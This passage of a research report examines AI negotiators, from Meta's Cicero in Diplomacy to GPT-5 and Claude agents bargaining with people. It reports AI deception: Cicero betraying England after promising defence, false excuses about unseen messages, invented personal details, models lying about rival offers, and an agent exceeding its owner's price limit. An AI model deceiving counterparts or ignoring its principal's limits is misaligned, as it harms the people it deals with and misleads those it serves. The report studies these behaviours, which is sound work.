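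P(a) ∝ τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose move a, Q(a) is the share of the final score the player could expect from it, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. Suppose people attack 20% of the time and hold back 80%, but Q is 0.05 higher for attacking. If λ is 0.05, the predicted chance of an attack rises to about 40%. The planner repeated this for all the players, because the value of each move depends on what the others do. It then chose Cicero's best move against those predictions.

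Cicero's chosen move became part of an "intent", a plan that also included a move for the person it was talking to. For that person, the planner picked the move that would help Cicero most, out of those they were reasonably likely to make. The language model then wrote a message to fit the intent. If the plan was to move into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the message might ask for that support.

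To teach the language model this skill, the researchers needed old messages labelled with plans. Some senders had lied, so the researchers couldn't use the senders' actual moves as the labels. Instead they trained another model to infer the moves that a message implied, leaving out the 5% of turns most likely to be followed by a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". A false promise to support Germany would therefore usually get the label "support Germany", and the language model learned to announce whatever plan it was given.

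Cicero's messages matched its plans fairly reliably. Experts checked messages from 126 game situations, before any filtering, and judged 93% of them consistent with Cicero's plan. A filter then looked for the remaining mismatches, and caught 65% of them in a small test.

Another filter removed messages that could damage Cicero's position. When the choice of wording mattered enough, Cicero predicted how the recipient would respond to each of eight draft messages and discarded the three with the worst expected results. The supplement explains the filter by comparison with rock-paper-scissors, where a player shouldn't reveal that they are about to play rock. The filter did not check whether a message was misleading.

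### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, Mike Lewis, who had also led the work on the Facebook bots, made the stronger claim that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab", because its messages matched the moves it planned at the time, but wrote that "sometimes it changes its mind".

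The team presented honesty as good strategy. Adam Lerer, a member of the team, said they had abandoned deception partly because Cicero was poor at judging how much a lie would hurt it later. Andrew Goff, a *Diplomacy* champion who worked on the project, told Vice for *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero played better when it didn't lie, even when it openly told a player that it was attacking them, though he gave no figures for the improvement. He said it had learned not to volunteer information but usually answered direct questions honestly.

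In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues challenged this account with transcripts of Cicero's games. In one, Cicero played France and discussed an invasion of the North Sea with Germany. It next promised England that it would defend the area, and then told Germany that England believed the promise. Cicero won that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero didn't just change its mind, because it had agreed to the betrayal before it made the promise.

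In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep troops out of an area between them, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia, and when Russia's player asked why, it said it had expected Russia to attack first. Cicero could have changed its plans in both cases.

*We need to talk about Cicero*, a later essay, considers whether even the North Sea episode could fit Lewis's description. Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so it might have planned to help England when it made the promise and switched back to siding with Germany moments later. The essay calls this technically possible but an absurd way to think about deception, because a plan that lasts a few seconds is hardly an intention.

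We would need a record of Cicero's plan at the moment it wrote to England to tell which account is right, and the transcripts contain only the messages. Either way, Cicero caused England's false belief and then used it, so the episode counts as exploitation in the sense defined earlier.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classes Cicero as deceptive, using a definition based on what a system leads people to accept, regardless of what its developers intended.

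### How truthful messages can mislead

Suppose Cicero, playing France, plans to stay out of the English Channel and tells England so. England moves its fleet elsewhere. Two minutes later, Germany offers to help France attack, and Cicero's planner switches to taking the Channel. Warning England would bring the fleet back, so the filter would probably reject that message. England loses the Channel, although the only message it received was true when Cicero sent it.

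Checking each message against the plan behind it would reveal nothing wrong here. Measuring England's beliefs right after the message could also miss the problem, because those beliefs were still correct then. Researchers would have to compare England's beliefs with Cicero's plans at the end of the turn.

Cicero had little reason to stick to a plan once it had announced it. To choose its own move, it maximised:

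u(a) + 0.003 × ln τ(a)

Here u(a) is Cicero's expected share of the final score, from 0 to 1, and τ(a) is again the probability that a person would choose that move after the same conversation. The second term favours moves that fit what Cicero has said, because people often do what they say they will. But its weight is only 0.003. If people in that position would keep their word 90% of the time and break it 10% of the time, the advantage of keeping it is 0.003 × ln 9, or about 0.007. Cicero would therefore break its word to raise its expected share of the score by more than 0.7 percentage points.

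A person might hesitate longer than Cicero before betraying an ally, because allies remember betrayals. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect its relationships over the rest of the game.

The link between plans and messages also covered only moves on the board, so it could not prevent false statements about other things. When Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes and a player asked where it had been, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The researchers had blocked about 100 words and phrases to stop the language model from inventing personal details and similar falsehoods, but it could still produce some.

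Some false excuses were more useful. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero. He recalls that Cicero often stopped writing to players once it had decided to act against them, because the filter rejected every honest message it could have sent. If it was still working with the player on the next turn, it often apologised for not seeing their message in time. Zijlstra says this "worked surprisingly well", provided Cicero didn't repeat it with the same player. People often forgave the move as a mistake and went on cooperating, while Cicero kept what it had gained.

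This is the most direct evidence that deceit helped Cicero against people, but it is one expert's recollection and doesn't include how often the excuse appeared or how those games ended.

### Measuring lies and persuasion

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 new games to examine how Cicero communicated. Two to four people played in each game and copies of Cicero filled the other places, so people took 69 places overall and Cicero took 99. The researchers recruited players from *Diplomacy* forums, paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and told them beforehand that a bot would be playing.

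Before each round of talks, people entered the moves they intended to make. They also marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and whether they believed each message they received. For Cicero, the researchers logged the planner's intents. A program then translated the messages into a structured form so the researchers could compare them with the moves.

They counted persuasion as successful when a player made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. They counted a commitment as broken when a player said they would make a move and did not, whether or not the player had meant to deceive. Kramár and colleagues had used the same idea of a broken commitment in their work on agreements between agents.

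| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Suggestions that changed the recipient's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to a person | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Cicero broke its word less often per message than people did, and people were about half as likely to follow its suggestions as another person's. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude from this that Cicero was both less deceptive and less persuasive than people.

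The difference in deception is less clear over a whole game, because Cicero sent about 205 messages to a person's 107. The counts behind the table work out to about 1.3 broken commitments per game for each Cicero and 1.4 for each person. The detector was also unreliable. Experts checked about 4,800 messages, of which it had flagged 39. Only 20 of those were real cases, and it had missed eight others. It could not detect a false promise of a general alliance or an invented excuse about an unseen message.

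People suspected Cicero of lying more often than they suspected each other. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were poor at spotting lies, and correctly identified only five in 2,276 messages between people. Their distrust may partly explain why Cicero persuaded them so rarely. By the end of a game they could usually tell which players were bots, so this result doesn't show how persuasive Cicero was in 2022, when its opponents thought it was a person.

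People also lied to Cicero more than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 273 lies to Cicero and 45 to people, or 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent. But people sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent each other, so they lied in about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to people.

### Better moves or better talk

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the places, so it would have won about 14 if it had been no better than the people. For every power, Cicero ended with more centres on average than people did. The gap was largest for Austria, where Cicero averaged 7.9 centres and people 1.0, and smallest for Italy, at 4.1 and 3.9. Its success in 2022 probably didn't depend on passing as human, since it still won when people knew a bot was present and could often identify it.

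Wongkamjan and colleagues tested how much Cicero's messages helped it by having copies of it play 180 games against each other. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent normal messages, messages about moves only, or random messages from old games. The most effective kind of message gained only 0.2 centres more than random messages, a difference within the margin of error. Playing France instead of Russia, which is of average strength, gained 2.8 centres.

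These games show that Cicero's words had little effect on other copies of Cicero, but people may respond differently. The supplement to the 2022 paper describes similar tests against agents that imitated human players, in which silent agents did poorly even when they chose strong moves. The imitation agents responded to the number of friendly messages and hardly at all to their content, so the test probably overstates the value of talk. In the league games with people, Cicero and other players supported each other's units more effectively than they would have under the moves Cicero planned before any talk, though pairs of people coordinated better. Cicero therefore gained something from negotiating, but much of that gain may have come from honest cooperation.

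An agent can mislead an opponent without words. Meta's team also built Diplodocus, an agent for a version of the game in which players don't talk. Zijlstra recalls a game in which Diplodocus repeatedly supported his units for no tactical reason, which he took as an offer of friendship. When he left himself slightly exposed, it attacked him at once. A study that examines only messages would miss this kind of deception, which can be part of strong play on the board.

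Newer tests of general-purpose language models also suggest that skill at talking and skill on the board are separate, although the models played each other instead of people. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), OpenAI's o3 outscored Moonshot's Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when the players couldn't talk. When they could, its lead shrank to 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1 did worse when negotiation was switched on, although its messages almost always matched its stated aims. A strong planner may lose some of its lead when the other players can coordinate against it.

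Cicero's lead over people is much larger than that of the strongest Facebook bot, and there is better evidence that the lead came mainly from strong moves than from deceit. Cicero rarely broke its promises, but deceit could still have contributed, because a single betrayal at the right moment can decide a game. Researchers could measure that contribution by raising the weight of 0.003 in Cicero's formula until it nearly always kept its word, then having that version and the original play against people. The difference in their scores would show how much Cicero gained from being free to break its promises.

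## Do language models take a larger share than people?

Unlike Cicero, which was trained for the one game it played, general-purpose language models negotiate without such training. In the most direct test so far, OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 60% of the surplus when haggling over a price with business students, but slightly less than the students when negotiating several terms of a job. Few experiments have had people and language models negotiate with each other. Researchers have more often studied the two separately or had models bargain with each other, and predicting from those results how a person would fare against a model requires extra assumptions.

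### GPT-5 against business students

Zhu and colleagues recruited students at the end of an MBA negotiation course. Each student negotiated with GPT-5 in free text for up to six rounds. The students received course credit, feedback and entry into a cash lottery, so they had little money at stake.

In the property sale, the student was always the seller and negotiated with one of two randomly assigned versions of the model. One was plain GPT-5, and the other had extra prompts that made it track what the student seemed to want and set goals and tactics for each round. In a set of 68 negotiations, balanced by version and by who spoke first, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. In the earlier house sale, where the zone of possible agreement runs from $225,000 to $235,000, a buyer with that share would pay about $228,970, or roughly $1,000 less than the midpoint. GPT-5's lead was statistically significant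 in both versions. Its share was slightly higher with the extra prompts, but the difference could be due to chance.

The strongest Facebook bot got good terms in its deals but lost the benefit because so many partners walked out. GPT-5 mostly avoided this, with 92.1% of 89 property talks ending in a deal. The agent took 60.3% of the available surplus in completed deals, so if failed talks count as zero, it averaged about 55.5% and the students about 36.6%. GPT-5's average is higher than the 50% each that two people would get if they always agreed and split evenly, which is a generous benchmark because real pairs sometimes fail to agree.

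However, Zhu and colleagues never had two people negotiate this sale with each other. Their 167 human sessions were the 89 property talks, 55 talks with GPT-5 about a job, and 23 talks in which two students negotiated a different job. GPT-5's lead may therefore partly come from an advantage in being the buyer, although the human pairs in the house sale studied by Shah and colleagues typically settled at the midpoint.

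The job negotiation removed that problem by assigning roles at random. In 40 balanced talks, the students took 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The students had just had a lesson on bargaining over several issues. Zhu and colleagues stress that even with this coaching the students could not reliably beat the model, but it is equally possible that the coaching wiped out GPT-5's lead. The results don't show which interpretation is right, because the task, coaching, roles and setting all changed together. The students also did the job task as a take-home assignment, so they could have taken more time or asked another chatbot for help.

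In a multi-issue task, a party's share of the surplus can also mislead, because pairs reach different totals. Pairs of students reached 87% of the largest possible total in the similar job scenario, while two copies of GPT-5 reached 96%, or 97% with the extra prompts. If GPT-5 and a student together reached a hypothetical 95%, the shares above would give the student 51% of the maximum and GPT-5 44%. Two students who split their 87% evenly would get about 44% each. The student would therefore do better against GPT-5 than against a classmate, while GPT-5 would do no better than a person.

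Many models did worse than GPT-5 at finding joint gains. Without the extra prompts, pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80% of the maximum and pairs of GPT-4.1 reached 81%, both significantly below the students. Poor arithmetic may be one reason, since a negotiator who can't work out what a salary or a start date is worth will struggle to trade one for the other. Across several scenarios, GPT-5 calculated correctly 99.6% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 5.4%. But arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because xAI's Grok-3 calculated correctly only 15.3% of the time and still did about as well as the students. With the extra prompts, none of the 13 models did significantly worse than people.

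### Did GPT-5 lie to the students?

GPT-5 gained its lead in price-only negotiations, where models lie most. In talks between models, the lie rate of o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, was 6.4% in multi-issue scenarios and 46.8% when only price was at stake. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 23.3% and 50.4%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that negotiators who discuss only price can say little that the other side can check, so they rely on claims about costs, urgency and rival offers.

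The lie rates come from negotiations between models, so they don't show that GPT-5 beat the sellers by lying about such things. Lying also wasn't necessary for good results in those negotiations, since Grok-4 remained competitive with a lie rate of about 11%, among the lowest. The rates also don't measure how many lies the other side believed.

The reputation ratings are more worrying. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to rate how each negotiator would come across to its counterpart, and checked the ratings against human annotators. In any one pairing, the model with the better reputation tended to take less of the surplus. But GPT-5.2 had one of the two highest scores despite a lie rate of about 34%, which suggests that frequent lying need not make a negotiator look like a bad partner. Similarly, the partners of the fixed-pie liar in the first Human-Agent League did not dislike it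 for winning.

### Chatbots as buyers and suppliers

Experiments on trade between businesses show that a model's instructions and communication style can change how much it takes from people. *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which people played a supplier and a chatbot built on ChatGPT played the buyer. Two were laboratory experiments with undergraduate business students, and the third was an online experiment with professional negotiators. The researchers prompted the chatbot either to compete or to collaborate.

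The competitive chatbot got a larger price discount and better payment terms than the collaborative one, and it finished sooner. Suppliers trusted the collaborative chatbot more, were more satisfied with the outcome, and were more willing to deal with it again. Hüffmeier and colleagues found the same trade-off between money and goodwill in bargaining between people. The chatbot results fit the toughness reading, since the competitive chatbot gained by being insistent, which people resented.

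Suppliers who faced the competitive chatbot also wrote more like it, using more insistent and intimidating language, but they still got worse terms. The type of product made no significant difference either, though one would expect suppliers of a bottleneck item, which a buyer can't easily get elsewhere, to hold out for more than suppliers of routine goods.

Every supplier negotiated with a chatbot, so a company can use the experiments to choose a prompt but not to determine whether the chatbot did better than a human buyer would have. A person told to bargain competitively might have won the same discount.

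Chen and Huang (2026) reversed the roles, with people as retailers and language models as their suppliers. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, the two sides bargained over a wholesale price and a quantity, and in most conditions the results resembled those of earlier experiments between people. In one situation, when the retailers bore the inventory risk and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the models secured higher wholesale prices and shifted surplus towards themselves.

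A retailer bears the inventory risk if it has to pay for goods it fails to sell. Suppose a shop orders 100 coats at $60 each and sells them at $100. If it sells them all, it makes $4,000. If it sells only 50, it takes in $5,000 after spending $6,000, so it loses $1,000. If the supplier took back unsold coats, the shop would instead make $2,000 on the 50 it sold. Bearing the risk makes it harder for a retailer to tell whether $60 is a bad price, because the answer depends on demand it can't foresee.

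That could explain why the models gained there, but not why the gain depended on the lack of free text. Perhaps a retailer who can write messages gets a better price by asking questions, explaining her risk or appealing to fairness. Deception doesn't easily explain the result, because the models took more when they could send only prices and quantities, and so couldn't lie about their costs in words. Some retailers may have accepted poor prices because they misjudged their own risk, in which case the models would have exploited a predictable error without causing it.

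Chen and Huang took their benchmark from earlier experiments, so differences between participants or instructions could explain part of the gap. Fu and colleagues ran their own experiment, covered in the next section, and randomly assigned people to a human or an AI opponent. The MIT competition collected far more negotiations between people and language-model agents, but its organisers have not published what the people earned.

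### The same game played apart

Qian and colleagues designed a chip-trading game that people and models played in separate groups. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Everyone values a green chip at $0.50, and each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players take turns proposing trades, and after nine proposals each player's payoff is the increase in the value of their chips.

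Suppose green chips are worth $0.50 each to both Ana and Ben, while blue chips are worth $0.20 to Ana and $0.90 to Ben. If she gives him four blue chips for four green ones, she gains 4 × (0.50 − 0.20) = $1.20 and he gains 4 × (0.90 − 0.50) = $1.60. If she asks for seven green chips instead, she gains $2.70 and he gains $0.10. Many people would refuse such a lopsided trade, even though accepting it would leave them better off.

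People and models reached similar totals in the medium-difficulty version, at 59% and 62% of the largest possible gain. OpenAI's GPT-4o did about as well as people overall, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Two newer, smaller models could not reliably propose valid trades.

The best players were programs written for this game, which reached 74% to 80% of the maximum, depending on the version. Each one kept a list of the values the other players might have, with a probability for each. It then proposed the trade that maximised:

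(chance that somebody accepts) × (own gain if they do)

After each proposal, the program ruled out any chip values that did not fit the players' answers. If Ben refused to give seven green chips for four blue ones, it would rule out any value above $3.50 for the four blue chips, or $0.875 each.

The programs' strategy relied on players accepting any trade that brought them a gain, however small. Copies of the same program do this, but people often refuse offers they find unfair. If Ben turned down Ana's seven-chip demand out of annoyance, the program would wrongly calculate that he placed little value on blue chips. An agent that does best against copies of itself could therefore do much worse with people, as the older agents that followed the equilibrium strategy did.

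The totals also cannot show who takes the larger share, because the average player in a group of three always gets a third of that group's total.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026), a follow-up, uses the same game but gives people help from a language model, as an advisor, as a coach, or as a delegate that trades for them. Its baseline is 72 of Qian and colleagues' participants, who reached 54% of the best possible gain without help. The paper reports an advantage for the delegate and examines how much of it arises because people with an advisor or coach change or reject the model's proposals. If people often discard good proposals, a person with an advisor may do worse than one who hands over the negotiation. Here too the model works for the person, so the results do not show how people would fare if it worked for someone else.

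### Why the house sold for less

Shah and colleagues' house-sale experiment has the same problem, although its negotiators bargained over a single price. They took the human results from an earlier experiment and had each of four OpenAI models play both buyer and seller in 100 negotiations. Some negotiators could chat, while others could only exchange numbers.

| Negotiators | Median price with chat | Seller's share of the surplus | Median price with numbers only |
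|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | $230,000 | 50% | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% | $228,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% | $225,000 |

The models settled near the lowest price the seller could accept. They could be strong buyers or weak sellers, and negotiations between two copies of a model can't show which. A person selling to GPT-4.1-mini would lose heavily in the first case, while a person buying from it would get a bargain in the second. Averaged over both roles, a model negotiating with itself always gets exactly half of the surplus in its deals, as people do when they negotiate with each other.

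Several sellers revealed their reservation price early, which suggests weakness. The prices also moved for reasons unrelated to bargaining strength. In one variation, the buyer had a strong outside option and no time pressure, and so should have gotten a low price however the house was described. With o4-mini, the median price was $235,000 when the prompts described the house and comparable sales nearby, and $225,000 when they did not. That difference spans the whole of the original bargaining zone.

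A person who negotiates with such a model may therefore gain or lose a lot because of details that seem unimportant. This is a reason to doubt that a gap found with one prompt would persist with another, including in tests with human partners.

Shah and colleagues also classified the tactics in the talks and found that o4-mini invented an outside option 7% of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5% and people 3%. With 100 talks per model, the four-point difference between o4-mini and people could easily be chance. The models invented such options more often when the prompts left out the description of the house and its neighbours, perhaps because they had fewer true arguments to use.

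These rates are low compared with some of the lie rates that Zhu and colleagues report, but they cover only invented outside options, while Zhu and colleagues counted false claims more broadly. Neither study's rates show that a model exploited a person, since the listener was another model and a listener may ignore a lie. In Shah and colleagues' study, prices favoured the buyer whichever side invented an outside option, and a seller who lies about having another offer but still sells at her minimum gains nothing from the lie.

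### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent could also outperform people by identifying what they value and trading accordingly. Cosentino and colleagues tested whether models do this in their car negotiations, where the two sides settled ten terms at once. They ran most of the negotiations with Alibaba's Qwen3 and repeated them with DeepSeek-R1. Both models write out their reasoning before making an offer, so the researchers could compare what a model wrote about its partner with what it did next.

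They rescaled the terms to run from 0 to 1 and calculated two numbers each time an agent changed its offer. The first measures how far the new offer moves towards what the agent thinks the other side wants:

c = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

Here Δ is the change in a term, and d is +1 or −1 depending on whether the agent believes the other side wants that term to rise or fall. The sum covers every term the agent mentioned when it reasoned about its partner. The second number measures what the agent gained in the same move on the K terms it cares about most:

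g = (1/K) × Σ sign(θ) × Δ

θ is the agent's own weight on a term, so sign(θ) is +1 if the agent's goal is to raise the term and −1 if its goal is to lower it.

Suppose a dealer's agent cares most about the price and the down payment, and believes the buyer wants the car quickly. It shortens the delivery time by 0.2, so c is 0.2. If it leaves the price and down payment unchanged, g is 0, and it has conceded without getting anything in return. If it also raises the price by 0.1, g is (0.1 + 0) / 2 = 0.05, and it has made a trade. A good negotiator's concessions should usually come with a positive g.

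As noted earlier, the models often gave things away. The two sides' combined score, in which each side's ideal deal counts as 1, rose from 1.096 when neither side was informed to 1.148 when both were. That is a gain of less than 5%, although the information should make good trades much easier to find.

This fits the weak-bargainer reading, but the result doesn't extend to all language models. In Zhu and colleagues' job scenario, copies of GPT-5 found nearly all the available gains. GPT-5 may use what it knows about its partner better than Qwen3 does, or the job negotiation may have been easier than one with ten terms.

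### When one side has the stronger model

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested what happens when the agents representing people differ in ability. Claude agents bought and sold belongings, including a snowboard and a folding bike, for 69 Anthropic employees, who each had a $100 budget. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents then negotiated on the company's messaging system without further human input.

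Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. People exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus runs, so the deals in the mixed runs were hypothetical. Participants did not learn which run was real until the end.

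Opus agents got better prices than Haiku agents. Opus got $3.64 more on average for the 44 items that it sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one run, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in the other. Across all 782 deals, after allowing for differences between items, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were 13% and 12% of the average price, which was about $20. People with an Opus agent also completed about two more deals each.

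Anthropic warns that part of the price advantage may come from finding better partners, because agents chose whom to deal with. The price gap also can't be converted into a share of the surplus, because nobody assigned the items a value. A difference of $2.68 would be a small share if the buyer was willing to pay $40 more than the seller's minimum, but a large one if the buyer was willing to pay only $5 more.

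People represented by Haiku did not seem to mind. On a scale where 4 is fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off. The participants had an unusually good chance to notice, since they saw the results of all four runs side by side. But 28 people are too few to detect a modest preference, and each run gave a person different items, so someone who got a book she wanted in the Haiku run might prefer that run even if she had overpaid by $3. In an ordinary market, she would not see the other runs. The people who gave in to Equalist in the second Human-Agent League also never saw the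 better deal they had missed.

The agents sometimes made things up. One excused a slow reply by claiming it had been busy moving into a new home, much as Cicero claimed to have been on the phone with its girlfriend. Anthropic attributes this to the model acting like a person on the internet, and does not report any effect on prices.

In Anthropic's experiment, instructions mattered less than the choice of model. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for asking price, aggressive instructions made no significant difference, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. Herold and colleagues, however, found that a chatbot got better terms from people when given a competitive prompt. People may give way to insistence that a model would ignore. The prompts may also have been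 stronger, since Anthropic's participants gave only brief wishes about style. Vaccaro and colleagues found that dominant instructions did earn more per deal between models, so models do respond to how a counterpart bargains.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the idea with more control. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their tastes, and sent an agent to trade for them. They also ranked ten books themselves, so the company could check how well each agent's ranking reflected their tastes. The agent's order matched the person's for 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

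Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. When the company reran the markets dozens of times with other models and instructions, the choice of model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

*The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes another study that found a similar gap. Weaker seller agents made up to 14% less profit than sellers did in talks between equally capable agents. The article also describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for a phone when the buyer wanted to spend $500. An agent can therefore harm its owner by ignoring a limit as well as by bargaining badly.

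A stronger model does not always win more for its owner. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models negotiate supply contracts in 9,840 talks, in which the buyer knew more about demand than the seller. Doubling the product's retail price from 60 to 120, which left more to divide, raised the buyers' average share from 39.9% to 52.7%. The smaller models' shares rose most, and its larger share earned GPT-4o-mini significantly more profit as buyer. The flagship model's share changed less. Liang and Xu conclude that more capable models tend towards balanced deals, which benefit the other side but may disappoint a buyer who paid for a better model.

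### What this means for an unassisted person

Neither Project Deal nor Project Swap included people trading without an agent, so neither can show how they would fare against one. In Project Deal, Haiku, the weaker model, lost a few dollars per item to Opus, but a person in its place might do better or worse. She knows what she wants, whereas the agents in Project Swap had to guess what their users wanted from a short chat. She may also refuse an unfair price out of pride, or tire of the talks and accept one.

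The students' results against GPT-5 are a better guide. An ordinary seller who did as badly would get about 40% of the surplus in a price negotiation instead of half. In the house sale, that would cost her about $1,000, less than half a percent of the price. For a supplier that sells thousands of items on thin margins, losing a tenth of the surplus on every contract would matter much more.

An ordinary seller might do worse than the students, who had just finished a course in negotiation. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which students with this kind of training performed about as well as professionals. Stronger models have also replaced GPT-5, which dates from 2025. But someone selling her own house can ask a friend, wait a week or find another buyer, while the students had six rounds with a single opponent.

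With only a few changes, Zhu and colleagues' property-sale experiment could answer most of the open questions. Some students would sell to another student, to provide a human baseline, and some would play the buyer, to remove the advantage of the role. A third group would face a version of GPT-5 that could press for a low price but could not invent rival offers. Before and after negotiating, everyone would write down the highest price they thought the buyer would pay. The original experiment used 68 negotiations, and its code and data are public, so a few business schools could run the missing groups in a single term.

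## Do people concede more to a machine?

GPT-5's 60% share of the surplus in the property sale could reflect its bargaining skill or how the students treat machines. In experiments, people who think they face a machine usually offer it less than they would offer a person, and they accept unequal offers about as often from either. They concede more to a machine when they think it knows the market better than they do, when it displays anger, and, in some experiments, when its earnings may go to another person.

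### Dividing 100 points in Osaka

Fu and colleagues ran their three-stage game at the University of Osaka in March 2026 with 78 participants, mostly undergraduates. In one group of 26, people bargained with each other, and two other groups of 26 bargained with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. Everyone knew whether they faced a person or the model. Each participant played ten rounds, with a randomly assigned role each time.

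In each round, the first player proposes how to divide 100 points. If the second player refuses, she makes a counteroffer, and if the first player refuses that, he makes a final offer. If she refuses the final offer, both get nothing. Each refusal also multiplies the value of the points by 0.6 for the first player and 0.4 for the second. An even split at the second stage is therefore worth 30 points to the first player and 20 to the second. Participants received 500 yen for attending, plus 40 yen for each point they earned in one randomly chosen round.

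These rules favour the first player. If both players care only about points, the first player can keep almost everything at the final stage, because the second player gets nothing by refusing. Those points are worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 to him. At the second stage, she must therefore offer him 60, which is worth 60 × 0.6 = 36, and she keeps 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16. He can foresee this, so he opens by offering her 16 and she accepts. Hardly anyone in the experiment made such a low opening offer.

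In the third group, the researchers paid each participant either for her own points or, with equal probability, for the points the model had earned in her role against somebody else. Points left to the model could therefore go to another participant. The researchers did not explicitly tell participants this, but most people worked it out.

| Opponent | People's average opening offer | Unequal offers that people accepted | People's payoff when moving first | People's payoff when moving second |
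|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 85.3% | 51.4 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.2 | 86.0% | 56.3 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.4, whose earnings may go to a participant | 38.3 | 97.6% | 55.7 | 40.2 |

On average, people offered the model 3.5 points less than they offered each other, a gap of about 8%. They proposed an even split in 27 of 130 rounds with another person and 9 of 130 with the model. The gap in average offers remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, field of study and experience with ChatGPT.

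Overall, people responded no differently to an unequal offer from the model than to one from a person. However, the model opened with an offer of 40 points in 128 of 130 rounds, so the experiment shows how people respond to a machine that asks for 60% of the points but provides little evidence of how they would respond to one that asked for 80%.

Averaged over both roles, people earned slightly more against the model (46.5 points a round) than against each other (44.7). These averages cover only the people's earnings, so they don't show how much people earned compared with the model.

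First players earned more against the model than against people mostly because of what happened after a refusal. Opening offers earned them about 52 points a round in both cases. Between people, 88.5% of these offers were accepted, and the first player received 58.3 points on average when they were. Against the model, 84.6% were accepted, for an average of 61.8 points. But 11 of the 15 refusals between people ended in an impasse, whereas the model followed a refusal with a counteroffer that gave its partner 58 points on average, worth about 35 after the discount.

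In their counteroffers, people offered the model 19 points on average and other people 27, although with only 18 and 15 cases that difference could be due to chance. A person who refuses 40 points and then asks for 81 would get 81 × 0.4, or about 32, so she loses points by refusing even if her counteroffer is accepted. This was true of all 18 refusals of the model's offers and 11 of the 15 refusals of other people's offers. Some people therefore gave up money to turn down an unequal offer from a machine, even though the machine had nothing to lose.

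The model also often refused opening offers worth more to it than its own counteroffer. It usually countered with 60, as game theory prescribes, which leaves it only 16 points. In a separate test with the same instructions, Fu and colleagues gave the model every possible opening offer 100 times. It accepted an offer of 24 in 30% of cases, 30 in 62%, 34 in 84% and 38 in 98%.

We can use these rates to estimate how much a first player should offer the model. If he offers 30, he keeps 70 in 62% of cases. Otherwise he gets the usual counteroffer, worth 36, so he averages 0.62 × 70 + 0.38 × 36, or about 57 points. An offer of 34 averages about 61, an offer of 38 slightly more, and an offer of 42 about 58. People offered 38.2 on average, which was therefore close to the best offer. They may have cared less about being fair to a machine, or they may have found by trial the lowest offer it would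 usually accept. Participants who faced the model were somewhat more likely to report probing for that limit, but the difference was only marginally significant.

### Why people accepted more when someone else might benefit

In the third group, people refused only 3 of the model's 126 unequal offers, compared with 18 of 129 in the second group, even though they had less to lose by refusing because their own points counted only half the time. The most likely reason is that a refusal could now take money from another participant.

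The payment rule may also have encouraged acceptance, because each participant had a 50% chance of receiving what the model earned from someone else, so all of them stood to gain if everyone accepted its offers. A customer who haggles with a company's chatbot has no such stake in its success. The rule did not change opening offers. Fu and colleagues suggest that first movers were already in a strong position, and that any concern for the unknown recipient was too weak to make them give it up.

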